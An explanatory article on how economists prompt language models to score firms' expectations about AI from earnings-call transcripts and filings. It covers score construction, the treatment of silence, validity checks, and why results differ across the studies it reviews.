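# Scoring Firms' Expectations about AI with Language Models, and Checking the Scores

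## What is being measured, and why economists use language models to measure it

Economists have begun to use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to measure what company managers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do to their firms' productivity, jobs, investment and profits. They usually work from transcripts of earnings calls, the quarterly telephone or web meetings in which a listed company's managers present results and answer analysts' questions. A researcher gives the model a transcript and instructs it to rate what the speaker expects, and the model returns a number or category called an expectation score. Scoring many thousands of calls produces a dated series for each firm, which economists can compare with what the firm later spends and whom it hires.

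### Beliefs ahead of the statistics

A firm that orders servers or leaves a vacancy open is acting on what it expects in the coming years. Jha, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI, Managerial Expectations, and Economic Activity*, note that listed US corporations employ almost 30 percent of nonfarm workers and account for more than a quarter of GDP, so their managers' beliefs can affect the whole economy. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, point out that chief financial officers' expectations are correlated with important corporate decisions even when those expectations are biased or predict outcomes poorly, so a CFO who overestimates AI may still order chips.

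An experiment shows that beliefs about AI can change managers' plans. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos, chosen at random. Managers who watched a summary of evidence that AI displaces labour reported weaker intentions to adopt or promote AI than those who watched a neutral video, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Their staffing intentions were also 0.2 standard deviations lower. A video about productivity gains had no significant average effect, probably because most of these managers were already optimistic. The experiment recorded intentions minutes after the video, so it does not show whether budgets would also have changed.

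Official statistics show little effect of AI so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review of evidence up to mid-2026 by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found a boom in data-centre investment and fast-growing use of AI, but only small effects on the labour market and aggregate productivity. *AI and Productivity* (2026), an analysis of some 490,000 earnings calls by the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, shows a stark contrast between corporate talk and measured productivity. About 95 percent of the sentences that connected AI with productivity referred to future gains. Meanwhile, total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, had grown by 0.07 percent in a year, after adjustment for how intensively firms used these inputs. For now, research on AI and productivity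 that relies on managers' statements is mostly a study of expectations.

The statistics also lack a category for AI firms. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, instead sorted public firms by how they spoke about AI on their calls. In the first three quarters of 2025, capital investment by the "AI-positive" firms grew roughly 25 percentage points faster than that of the rest. Most of that group's contribution to growth came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which were building data centres to meet demand for AI computing. The gap is therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary insurer or retailer does when its managers become optimistic about AI.

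### Who speaks, and to whom

American managers used to explain their results privately to selected journalists, analysts and investors. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, banned this practice and required firms to share such context with everyone. Earnings calls already existed, but the rule made them the main way to share it, according to *Text as Data in Economic Analysis*, a survey of the field by Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2025). On a call, an executive, often the chief executive or finance chief, first reviews the quarter and the outlook. Financial analysts then ask questions, which managers answer without a script. A call lasts up to an hour and runs to about 7,500 words. Transcripts appear almost immediately and cover more than 12,500 firms from nearly 90 countries.

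The other common source is the annual report. In the United States this is Form 10-K, which public companies must file every year under strict accounting rules. A 10-K is more standardised than a call, but managers can speak more freely about what they expect on a call, because "safe harbor" rules give some legal protection to statements about the future. An analyst can also press them when an answer is vague.

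Economists have traditionally preferred evidence of what people do to what they say, because people can often say things without consequence. Hassan and colleagues reply that statements on an earnings call do have consequences, since the law punishes materially misleading statements, analysts remember evasions, and investors can check a promise against later conduct. This defence has limits, though, and the same survey gives two of them.

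The same survey describes two of the limits of this defence. Executives have learned to avoid words that might trigger automated selling, so the tone of calls has become more positive over the years. Managers explaining a poor quarter may also dwell on outside causes to draw attention away from the company.

### Four things that sound alike

A sentence about AI on an earnings call can do any of four jobs. The examples are invented.

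| What the speaker does | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Mentions AI | "Several of you have asked about AI this quarter." |
| Speaks well of AI | "We are thrilled by the great opportunities in AI." |
| Expects a stated economic effect | "By 2028 we expect AI to cut the cost of handling a claim by a fifth." |
| Uses AI now | "Since March our claims staff have drafted their letters with an AI tool." |

Only the claim about 2028 contains something definite for an expectation score to record, namely an outcome, a direction, a size and a date. The sentence about drafting letters belongs in an adoption measure, which records whether a firm uses or invests in AI now. Adoption measures have their own weakness, AI washing, in which firms exaggerate or invent such use. A firm can use AI every day and expect little from it, or expect a great deal from AI without having bought any.

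Confusing these leads to wrong conclusions. In *AI Optimism and Uncertainty*, Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2025) found that the number of sentences mentioning AI rose more than fivefold in the year after ChatGPT's release. Just over 30 percent of them were optimistic and 10 percent pessimistic, so a researcher who treated every mention as enthusiasm would have misread most of them. Tone is also a poor measure of the effect a firm expects. In Hassan and colleagues' data for 2023, Nvidia, which sells the chips, speaks very warmly of AI, while Universal Music Group, which worries about its copyrights, speaks coldly. Their tone doesn't show whether either firm expects its own staff to get more done.

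### Surveys and word counts

The obvious way to learn what managers expect is to ask them. A survey can put the same question to everyone, with a stated horizon. The quarterly survey of finance chiefs run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks never publishes individual answers, so respondents can't use them to impress investors. But Graham and colleagues note that surveys are expensive, come at fixed intervals and cover only companies whose executives choose to reply. "Firm Data on AI" is large for a survey, reaching nearly 6,000 executives in four countries according to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*. Even a large survey can't go back and ask what a manager thought in 2019, free of hindsight, whereas a transcript from 2019 records what the manager said at the time.

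Economists worked with text long before they had software for it. Christina and David Romer, for example, studied records of Federal Reserve policy meetings for a well-known 1989 paper. Computers then let economists treat text as data on a large scale. *Text as Data* (Gentzkow, Kelly and Taddy, 2019) describes the three steps involved: turn the raw text into numbers, use those numbers to predict the unknown quantity of interest, and use the predictions in an ordinary economic analysis.

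For years the main tool was the dictionary measure, a score made by counting words from a fixed list. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a widely used list of positive and negative financial words in 2011. A very short list is enough for a narrow topic; Hassan and colleagues found that the single word "Brexit" captured discussion of Britain's departure from the European Union. Broader topics need longer lists. To find talk of politics, Hassan and colleagues compared a politics textbook with an accounting textbook and kept the two-word phrases common in the first and rare in the second. Other researchers used a machine-learning program to propose phrases, which people then accepted or rejected. Most recently, researchers have left the whole decision to a language model, which judges each passage using a description of the topic.

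Kalyani and Li's measure of AI sentiment shows how a dictionary measure works in practice. They find every sentence containing a term such as "AI", "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", count the positive and negative words in those sentences, and compute

AI sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / all sentences in the call.

Suppose one call of 400 sentences has 12 positive and 6 negative words in its AI sentences, while another of the same length has 6 positive and no negative words. Both score 6/400, or 0.015, although the first manager expresses mixed views and the second only positive ones. The formula also doesn't capture what the manager expects to happen, or when.

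Dictionary measures are also quite noisy. Hassan and colleagues compared a political-risk score from earnings calls with one from 10-K filings and estimated that about half the variation across firms and quarters was measurement error, the difference between a score and the true value. That estimate assumes the errors in the two sources are independent. If managers slant both documents the same way, the estimate counts the shared slant as signal and understates the error. Still, Hassan and colleagues note that accounting-based estimates of firm productivity are about as noisy.

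### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. A user gives it text called a prompt, which for measurement usually contains a question, the permitted answers and the passage to rate. For example, Jha and colleagues asked ChatGPT how a firm expected its optimism about the US economy to change over the next quarter, and offered five answers ranging from a substantial increase to a substantial decrease.

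A firm might say, "we expect AI to let us grow without adding staff". A word count may find "grow" on its positive list, or may find nothing. A list of hiring terms would do worse, because "adding staff" looks like recruitment. The meaning depends on how the words fit together. "Expect" puts the event in the future, "AI" is the cause, and "without" reverses "adding staff". A language model has been trained on many sentences with similar constructions, and its output depends on the whole sentence, so it can return "employment: no change" and "productivity: increase" even though the word "productivity" never appears.

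That second answer involves an inference, because a firm that plans to grow by raising prices need not increase its output per worker. The first answer is ambiguous, because "no change" from today could still mean fewer jobs than the firm would have created without AI. A researcher has to settle such cases before scoring anything, by defining the construct, which is what the measure is meant to capture. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, suggest asking how one would label the text with unlimited time and money. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, take this to mean writing a careful rubric that settles the borderline cases and giving it to experts.

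Language models appeal to economists in large part because experts are expensive. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a measurement tool*, estimate that rating 100,000 church sermons on ten attributes would cost between $43 and $1,083 with OpenAI's models, against about $700,000 for human readers paid $15 an hour. They also judge the models' ratings generally indistinguishable from people's. In their survey, Hassan and colleagues are warier, arguing that a researcher who delegates the judgement gives up control over the definition, and that two models may classify the same passage differently for reasons nobody can reconstruct. They advise using the simplest method that works. That advice is sound for finding talk of Brexit but harder to follow for expectations about staffing, where a word list would have to include every way a manager might put the point. Both groups have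 commercial ties. Two of the three researchers behind the cost estimate did the work at OpenAI, and four of the six behind the survey co-founded a company that provides tools for analysing earnings calls.

### Reliability, validity and the missing true value

Reliability means that repeated or alternative measurements of the same thing agree. A bathroom scale is reliable if someone steps on it three times in a minute and it shows 74 kilograms each time. Validity means that a score captures the construct it is said to capture. Even a steady scale reading has poor validity as a measure of fitness, because weight does not capture fitness.

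Expectation scores can fail in the same way. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models rate the same earnings calls for sentiment, among other things. The models ranked the calls similarly, with an average correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement). But their combined score had a correlation of only about 0.3 with an established dictionary measure of sentiment. The models can all be wrong even when they agree, though the dictionary measure can also be wrong. Boustanifar and Mansouri treat agreement between models as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

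With a bathroom scale, a certified weight settles the matter. A manager's belief offers nothing of the kind, since nobody can observe it directly. A careful human reader can establish what the manager said, which may differ from what the manager thinks. The total error therefore has two parts:

score − belief = (score − careful reading) + (careful reading − belief).

Better models and prompts can shrink the first part but not the second, which arises when a manager slants statements for investors. Later events alone cannot show whether a manager did this, because a manager may sincerely expect a gain that never comes.

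Researchers therefore combine several imperfect checks. They compare scores with human coding, executives' survey answers and firms' later behaviour, test for information and biases the model acquired in training, and re-score the same texts with other prompts, models and model versions. *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, an earlier paper by Jha and co-authors, applied two of these checks to a score for planned investment. The score correlated strongly with finance chiefs' survey answers and predicted capital spending up to nine quarters ahead. Firms report capital spending in their accounts but not the productivity they gain from AI, so expectations about those gains are much harder to check.

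## How a prompt turns a transcript into a score

The most developed method for scoring expectations comes from Jha and colleagues, who have circulated versions of their paper since 2024. In the November 2025 version, they applied the method to nearly 150,000 earnings calls held between 2006 and 2023. The US National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper as a working paper in October 2026.

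### Building the AI Economy Score

The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could take in only about 3,000 words at a time. They therefore cut each transcript into parts of at most 2,500 words, which left room for the model's answer. A typical call of 7,500 words makes three parts.

Each part goes to the model with the same prompt. The researchers tell the model that it is a finance expert and that it must rely on this text only. They then ask how the firm expects its optimism about the US economy to change over the next quarter. The model has to pick one of five answers and explain its choice in a sentence, or else reply that the text provides no information. The researchers turn the replies into numbers:

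| Model's reply | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Increase substantially | 1 |
| Increase | 0.5 |
| No change | 0 |
| Decrease | −0.5 |
| Decrease substantially | −1 |
| No information is provided | 0 |

A call's score is the average of the scores for its parts. A call whose three parts are rated "increase", "no change" and "decrease substantially" scores (0.5 + 0 − 1)/3, or −0.17. For each quarter, the researchers average the call scores within each of 19 industries to get industry scores, and across all firms to get a national score, which they call the AI Economy Score. Every firm has the same weight, so a small restaurant chain affects the national score as much as Walmart does.

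The "AI" in the score's name refers to the technology that produces it. The score measures optimism about the US economy, not managers' views of AI. It fell sharply in the 2007–2009 recession, when AI hardly came up on earnings calls.

The question is also odd because it asks about a change in optimism. If the model took it literally, a manager who has been optimistic all year and expects to stay optimistic should count as "no change". The model seems to have taken it less literally. Jha and colleagues counted phrases in its explanations, with words reduced to their base forms, and found "firm remain optimistic" among the ten most common three-word phrases for high scores and "firm remain cautious" among the ten most common for low scores. The score probably reflects how optimistic managers are more than how their optimism is changing.

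The optimism is not always about the economy, either. Jha and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the explanations for positive scores by topic. About 35 percent concerned financial performance and growth prospects, 32 percent consumer demand, and only 16 percent macroeconomic conditions. One passage that received the full score of 1 does not mention the US economy. In it, a software company raises its own outlook for 2024 and cites interest in generative AI.

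Still, the model did not treat every question as a question about the company. Its scores averaged 0.34 for the firm's own prospects and −0.01 for the economy. These averages can't show whether managers are much more upbeat about their own firms or just say less about the economy, since a transcript that doesn't mention a topic scores zero on it.

Jha and colleagues checked the model's work by reading a random sample of about 1,000 calls together with its responses. They judged the responses to be of consistently high quality and similar to human assessments, but they give no rate of agreement. They also saw the model's answers as they read, and a reader checking a plausible answer is more likely to accept it than one who has already coded the call without seeing it. Their check makes gross failure unlikely, but it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong.

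### What the score forecasts

Jha and colleagues then tested whether the national score helps to forecast the economy. Their main equation, slightly shortened, is

ln(GDP in quarter t+1 / GDP in quarter t−1) = α + β × score in quarter t + controls.

The controls are two interest-rate measures, past GDP growth and, in some versions, the GZ spread, an index of the extra interest that companies pay to borrow. Economists already use the spread to predict recessions. The table shows how much faster each outcome grew when the score was one standard deviation (0.022) higher.

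| Outcome | Without the GZ spread | With the GZ spread | How far ahead the score predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real GDP | 1.4 points | 0.7 points | 4 quarters |
| Industrial production | 2.9 points | 1.1 points | about 7 quarters, weakly after the third |
| Employment | 1.4 points | 1.2 points | 10 quarters |

So nearly half of the apparent effect on GDP, and more than half of the effect on industrial production, overlaps with what lenders already know. Adding the score to the GZ spread raised the explained share of variation in GDP growth from 45 to 49 percent. The score did best on employment, where it explained 36 percent of the variation and the spread explained 29 percent. It also outperformed the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running quarterly survey of economists. With both in the equation, the survey's GDP forecast no longer added anything significant.

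Jha and colleagues extended the method to 14 questions about topics such as revenue, wages, prices and staffing. They combined the answers into one score, weighting them by how well they had predicted firms' sales. This score predicted GDP up to 14 quarters ahead. Industry scores predicted each industry's output for up to four years.

These results should be read with some caution. The equation measures growth from the quarter before the calls, because that is the latest GDP figure available when managers speak, so some of the "forecast" growth has already happened. The sample has only 72 quarters, and a few extreme ones in 2008 and 2020 could account for much of the fit. The score also failed to predict the collapse of early 2020, as did nearly everyone. It remained predictive when the researchers anonymised the transcripts, and a related firm-level score remained predictive on calls held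 after the model's training data ended.

More important for AI research, a national average can forecast well even when the individual scores behind it are poor, because scores that are too high and too low largely cancel out over thousands of calls. These errors still matter to an economist who wants to know which firms expect AI to reduce their staff, since that depends on each firm's score.

### Changing the question to AI

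A researcher can reuse this method by changing the question. Jha and colleagues did so to ask about the firm's number of employees, its wage bill and the quantity it produces. To measure expectations about AI, the prompt has to name AI as the cause and state a comparison, such as the staff the firm would need without AI. For example, a retailer might plan to open 40 stores while expecting AI to shrink its head office. A question about the number of employees would yield "increase", which is correct but wouldn't show the effect the retailer expects from AI.

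**Finding the passages.** AI may take up two sentences of an hour-long call, so researchers often search for keywords first. Rice and Guerrini (2026) did this in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* to build an adoption measure from about 340,000 calls. Their keywords range from "machine learning" to product names such as "Claude", "Gemini" and "Runway". Because they search lower-cased text, a biotech manager's mention of "cash runway" also matches, and the language model has to reject that sentence. The model can't correct for relevant sentences that the search misses. If a manager promises that "digital agents will take half our calls by spring", the sentence contains none of the keywords and never reaches the model.

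The St. Louis Fed economists instead searched for productivity words such as "efficiency" and used the model to classify whether AI was involved. This can find references to AI under an unfamiliar name, but it misses effects on jobs or profits that a manager describes without using those words.

**How much text to show.** Both teams gave the model each matching sentence with the sentence before it and the one after. That is enough to work out what "it" refers to, but not to connect a savings target in the finance chief's opening remarks with a qualification forty minutes later. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked the economy question about whole transcripts, which newer models can take in at once. The model can then weigh the target against the qualification, but its answer alone doesn't show which sentences decided the score. For a separate prompt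 on credit risk, they required an exact quotation with every score. A text search can confirm that the quotation appears in the transcript, and a human reader can judge whether it supports the score.

A researcher who scores a call in pieces also needs a rule for combining the scores. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) codes a call as showing adoption if at least one segment does. This rule suits adoption, because a firm that has deployed one AI tool has deployed AI, but it suits expectations badly, because one enthusiastic remark would outweigh any number of doubts.

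Analysts also raise AI, sometimes when managers would rather discuss something else, and papers differ in how they treat analysts' words. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) counts only sentences spoken by management, in prepared remarks or in answers. Rice and Guerrini keep analysts' questions and tell the model that "you" in a question means the company. Wu and colleagues, in their credit-risk prompt, accept a point from an analyst's question only if the company confirms it.

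That last rule seems best for expectations. Suppose an analyst asks, "So AI lets you hold headcount flat next year?" and the chief executive replies, "That's right." The reply is useless without the question, and the question alone records only what the analyst thinks. Storing separate scores for the prepared remarks and the answers also makes sense, because lawyers and investor-relations staff can polish the prepared remarks in advance.

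Much of the extra precision that a scale from 0 to 100 seems to offer over five named answers is false. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found, using three sets of human-labelled political texts, that models cluster their scores on a few values and that different models produce different distributions. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) reviews such evidence and attributes the clustering to asking models for numbers directly, which makes the scale itself a source of measurement error.

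Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, partly remedies this problem. Before a model prints a number, it assigns a probability to each number it could print. If it gives 6 a probability of 10 percent, 7 a probability of 60 percent and 8 a probability of 30 percent, the printed score is 7, but the weighted average is 7.2. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* found that direct scoring with such averages worked at least as well as having the model compare texts in pairs, which is more laborious.

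Named categories are coarser, but a researcher can define each one. Converting them to numbers on the scale from −1 to 1 assumes that "increase substantially" counts exactly twice as much as "increase". Reporting the share of firms in each category avoids that assumption.

Scores are also easy to misread. Rice and Guerrini's model returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 for whether a passage shows that the company employs AI. This score doesn't measure how much AI the company uses, so a bank with one small chatbot can score 95 if its manager described the chatbot plainly. The sign of a score needs similar care, since −1 for AI's effect on employment means fewer jobs, which the manager may welcome.

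Rice and Guerrini instruct the model not to count plans that will take more than three months to materialise. That rule is sensible for a measure of adoption but would not work for an expectation score, because it would exclude any forecast about 2028. The St. Louis Fed economists had the model record whether each productivity effect had already happened, was happening or was still to come, so a researcher can keep only the future effects.

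The next quarter is a reasonable horizon for a question about the economy but a poor one for AI, whose effects may depend on new software, retraining and reorganisation. A score that combines savings expected in March with savings expected by 2030 is hard to compare with what a firm later reports. The output therefore needs a separate field for the date when the firm expects the effect, with "not stated" as an option.

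A software company may expect AI to raise its own sales, let its customers employ fewer people and put half its competitors out of business. One score can't represent all three expectations because they concern different parties. The same label can also refer to different outcomes, so anyone borrowing a score needs to check the question that produced it. The slides *Harnessing Generative AI for Economic Insights* (Jha, Qian and colleagues, 2025) use "AI Firm Score" for one firm's answer about the US economy, while the results of the November 2025 paper use it for the firm's own prospects.

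A prompt that settles most of these choices, for AI's effect on staffing, might read:

> This passage comes from an earnings call. Use analysts' questions only to understand the managers' replies. Compared with not using AI, how do the managers expect AI to change the number of people their own company employs in future? Choose one: large decrease, decrease, no change, increase, large increase, not stated. Give the date they mention, or "none". Copy the sentence that best supports your answer.

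The right answer for "we expect AI to let us grow without adding staff" is now "decrease", because without AI the firm would have had to hire.

### When a firm says nothing about AI

Even a well-designed prompt leaves open what to do with "not stated". Take a call in three parts. The first scores 0.5, and the other two contain no information. Under the rule behind the AI Economy Score, silence counts as zero:

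(0.5 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.17.

If the researcher instead drops the parts that are silent on AI, the score is 0.5/1 = 0.5. This is three times the first score, even though the model's answers are the same. A fourth part about taxes and exchange rates would lower the first score to 0.125 and leave the second at 0.5.

The higher figure records what the manager expects when AI comes up. The lower one mixes this with how much of the call AI took up. The same arithmetic applies when a researcher averages over firms:

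average with silence as zero = share that speaks × average among those that speak.

The choice may matter little for the AI Economy Score, because Jha and colleagues report that their main findings hold under different ways of combining the parts of a call. When the topic is AI, however, most firms say nothing. Rice and Guerrini found that only about 35 percent of listed firms mentioned AI by the end of 2025, after a steep rise since ChatGPT's release, and such mentions were rare before 2018. Firms that mention AI may also not state an expectation about it.

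Suppose 35 firms out of 100 discuss AI's effect on their productivity, and each scores 0.5. If the other firms count as zero, the average is 0.175. A year later, the average could double to 0.35 because 70 firms now discuss the effect, each still scoring 0.5, or because the same 35 firms now score 1. The published series would be the same whether the topic had spread or expectations had risen. Since talk of AI did spread quickly after 2022, a series built this way would have risen even if no manager had become more optimistic.

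Scoring silent firms as zero also distorts comparisons between industries. Rice and Guerrini report that about 75 percent of technology firms mention AI, compared with just over 10 percent in the sectors that mention it least. If the firms that mention AI scored 0.5 in both cases, technology would average about 0.38 and a sector with few mentions about 0.05.

Dropping firms that don't mention AI also creates a problem, because firms choose whether to discuss it. Managers who expect nothing from AI have little reason to bring it up, and those planning layoffs have good reason to avoid the subject. The average among the remaining firms may therefore be too optimistic as an estimate for all firms, and in industries where few firms discuss AI, it may be based on only a handful of calls.

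It is safer to record silence as a separate answer from the start. In their credit-risk prompt, Wu and colleagues tell the model to leave the score empty, rather than force one, when a call contains no qualifying evidence. A researcher who does the same for AI can publish both the share of firms that state an expectation and the average score among them. Anyone who prefers to count silence as zero can multiply the two. "No change" then applies only to firms that state that expectation, such as one whose chief executive tells analysts that AI will not alter the company's headcount.

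## What firms say about AI when a model reads their words

Four studies sort what companies say about AI into categories. *Measuring the Economic Impact of AI through Forward-Looking Firm Communications* (Liu, 2023), an early attempt, used GPT-3.5 to label sentences from company filings. In July 2026, three researchers at the St. Louis Fed published results from using a small open model to classify managers' remarks about productivity. The other two studies cover generative AI. *Verba volant, transcripta manent* (Ca' Zorzi, Manu and Lopardo, 2025), a European Central Bank working paper, classifies statements about it as opportunity, adoption or risk. *Corporate responses to generative AI* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates statements that contain an action initiative from mere mentions.

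The studies agree that firms talk about AI mostly in favourable terms. They seem to disagree about whether its effects have arrived yet.

### Which sentences the models read

Liu searched US companies' annual and quarterly filings from 2016 to 2022 for "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence". The share of firms using either phrase rose from about 10 percent to more than 30 percent. It rose from 12 to 62 percent in the information sector, but only from 5 to 8 percent in construction.

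GPT-3.5 then labelled the sentences containing these phrases. It had to choose one label, which could be "other", for each of five aspects of AI's impact: direction, significance, main topic, timing, and whether the firm was active or passive. The prompt included one worked example, a sentence about offering customers fraud detection with machine learning. Liu threw out passages of more than 100 words and replies that broke the rules, for instance by naming two topics, but these checks could not catch a wrong label in a correctly formatted reply.

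The St. Louis Fed economists instead searched for productivity words in 490,000 earnings calls from 5,198 firms between 2000 and 2025. The model then discarded irrelevant matches, such as a "productive meeting", leaving about 911,000 sentences. AI came up in 15.6 percent of the sentences from the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.5 percent three years earlier, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

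The economists call the model "Qwen3-3B". Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 release included models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but none with 3 billion in total. The name may be a misprint, and anyone repeating the work would need to ask which model they used. Neither Liu nor the St. Louis Fed economists report comparing the labels with human ones.

### Nearly everyone is positive

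In the filings Liu studied, 96 percent of the direction labels were "positive" and 4 percent were "negative". These shares add up to 100 percent, so they exclude the sentences that the model labelled "other", and Liu doesn't say how many there were.

Leaving out neutral sentences can change a result a lot. Kalyani and colleagues counted roughly 30 percent of sentences as optimistic and 10 percent as pessimistic. Without the neutral sentences, the optimistic share would rise to 30/(30 + 10), or 75 percent.

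The St. Louis Fed economists found that 95 percent of productivity sentences involving AI described productivity as rising. The model could also answer "unchanged" or "falling", so the high share isn't due to a lack of other options. The search words probably explain part of it. Managers who mention AI and "efficiency" together are usually promising more efficiency. The search misses fears that AI will copy the firm's products or take its customers, because managers express those in other words. The 95 percent therefore applies only to talk about AI and productivity, which is more positive than talk about AI as a whole.

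The search words can't fully explain this pattern, because the same search also found productivity sentences that don't involve AI. Only 75 percent of those described productivity as rising, while about 20 percent described no change. By this model's classification, talk about AI is more one-sided than other talk about productivity on the same calls.

Firms talk about AI differently on earnings calls than in filings, where they have to list their risks. *Top companies keep talking about AI* (2025), a Financial Times analysis reprinted in The Irish Times, found that 374 companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms had mentioned AI on earnings calls within a year, and that 87 percent of the calls were wholly positive about it. More than half of the S&P 500 cited cybersecurity as an AI-related concern in their filings in 2024.

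This makes Liu's 96 percent look odd, since it comes from filings, but the dates help to explain it. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports of British listed companies. In 2020, 13.8 percent of the reports described using AI and only 2.8 percent mentioned a risk from it. By 2025 the shares were 45.2 and 41.2 percent. If American filings changed in a similar way, Liu's sample ended just before companies began to write about AI's dangers, and the same prompt would produce much less agreement on filings from 2025.

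### Helping workers and replacing them

Labour was the most common topic in the filings Liu studied, with 49 percent of the labels, followed by investment with 32 percent. Revenue, competition and mergers made up the rest. The list of topics had no entry for costs, product quality or efficiency in general, so a sentence about faster claims processing had to go under "labor", "investment" or "other". These missing topics may have inflated labour's share.

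Liu also had the model answer more specific questions about workers:

| Does the text imply that AI will ... | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| increase worker productivity? | 96% | 3% | 0.4% |
| be mostly labour-augmenting? | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| displace workers? | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| create new tasks? | 23% | 3% | 75% |
| be mostly labour-displacing? | 8% | 31% | 61% |

"Mostly labour-augmenting" means that AI mainly makes workers more productive rather than replacing them. The 68 percent that fit this description and the 48 percent that expect displacement can include the same firms. For example, an insurer whose AI tool speeds up 200 claims handlers and replaces ten would belong in both groups.

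It is less clear that these answers reflect the managers' views. The fraud-detection sentence in Liu's prompt doesn't mention the company's staff, and many sentences in filings must be like it. A model that has to answer yes, no or uncertain about such a sentence will probably rely on what it has learned about AI in general. That would explain why it almost never answered no when asked whether AI raises productivity. Without a "not stated" option, the table may reflect what GPT-3.5 learned about AI in training as much as the opinions of American managers.

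### Now or later

Liu's model labelled the timing of AI's impact "current" in 45 percent of cases, "happened" in 19 percent and "planning" in 37 percent. The St. Louis Fed economists found that about 95 percent of productivity sentences involving AI referred to the future. The two studies used different questions and different texts, written at different times. Each difference could produce part of the gap, so the figures can't establish that AI's benefits have moved further away since 2022.

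The biggest difference is probably in the question. Suppose a manager says, "Our claims staff now draft their letters with AI, which will make us far more efficient." The staff already use AI, but the productivity gain is still to come. Liu asked for the timing of AI's "impact", which a model can easily take to mean the use, while the St. Louis Fed economists asked about the productivity effect. The same statement could therefore be correctly labeled "current" for Liu's question and "future" for the economists' question.

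The two studies of generative AI support this explanation. Jia and colleagues found that most discussions on earnings calls after ChatGPT's release contained action initiatives, and Ca' Zorzi and colleagues found a shift towards adoption on the calls of S&P 500 firms. The St. Louis Fed economists, who also read earnings calls, found that talk about the future dominated in 2023 as much as in 2025. So on earnings calls at about the same time, firms were describing both things they were doing with AI and gains they had not yet made.

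Liu's answer categories may also explain part of the gap. "Planning" covers what a firm intends to do, but a warning that AI might bring new competitors is about the future and isn't a plan. The model may have labelled such sentences "other", which would leave them out of Liu's shares. This can't explain all of the gap, however. Of every 100 sentences with a timing label, 63 were "current" or "happened". For those 63 to be only 5 percent of the total, there would have to be about 1,270 sentences, so the model would have had to label more than 1,100 forward-looking ones "other".

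The worked example may also have pushed the model towards labelling timing as "current". It begins "We continue to see opportunity to offer our fraud detection solutions", and Liu gives its timing as "current". A model that follows this example will count an opportunity as something that is already happening.

A stricter definition of current use gives a much lower figure for similar texts. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, used another small open model to classify 26,279 passages about AI from S&P 500 companies' filings, then corrected its totals with 1,000 hand-checked passages. A passage counted as operational only if it named the user, the technology and its purpose, and stated explicitly that the use was under way or complete. In 2017 to 2022, 26 percent of passages qualified, while 63 percent of Liu's labels from almost the same years were "current" or "happened". Karasan's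 sample has larger companies and some other kinds of filing, and its total includes general remarks. Still, the comparison suggests that definitions can change the result by tens of percentage points.

The type of text matters too. Filings describe the business as it stands, while managers on a call spend much of their time on the outlook. Even among productivity sentences unrelated to AI, roughly three-quarters referred to the future, and the share was about 20 percentage points higher for those about AI. The three-quarters baseline is a little suspicious, because managers also use these calls to review the quarter just ended. Either managers use words like "efficiency" mainly when discussing plans, or the small model labels too many sentences "future". Checking its labels against a few hundred hand-labelled sentences would show which.

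Finally, the periods barely overlap. Liu's texts end in 2022, when "machine learning" often meant software that had been running for years. The St. Louis Fed economists' sentences about AI come almost entirely from after ChatGPT's release, because almost none of the productivity talk before then was about AI. Karasan covers both periods with one method, and the share of passages describing current use fell from 26 percent in 2017–2022 to 13 percent in 2023–2025. But most of the added text was general or unclear rather than about plans or pilots, so the later period can explain why a smaller share of AI talk describes current use, but not why almost all of it would be about the future.

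Running both prompts on the same few thousand sentences, half from filings and half from calls, would cost very little and would show how much each difference contributes.

### Why a score that everyone gets says little

An economist who wants to know whether optimistic firms invest more needs some firms that are less optimistic. One way to see how well a label separates texts is to ask how often two of them, picked at random, would have different labels:

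chance of a difference = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + ...),

where each p is the share of texts with one of the labels. For Liu's five aspects, this gives:

| Aspect | Shares | Chance that two texts differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | positive 96%, negative 4% | 7% |
| Activeness | active 93%, passive 7% | 13% |
| Significance | moderate 49%, high 43%, low 8% | 57% |
| Timing | current 45%, planning 37%, happened 19% | 63% |
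| Topic | labour 49%, investment 32%, three others 19% | 64% |

So an economist can't use the direction of AI's impact to distinguish the sentences in 93 out of 100 pairs. The St. Louis Fed economists' question about whether productivity is rising distinguishes them in about 10 percent of pairs when AI is involved and 40 percent when it isn't. The question can therefore separate sentences, but it usually doesn't when the subject is AI.

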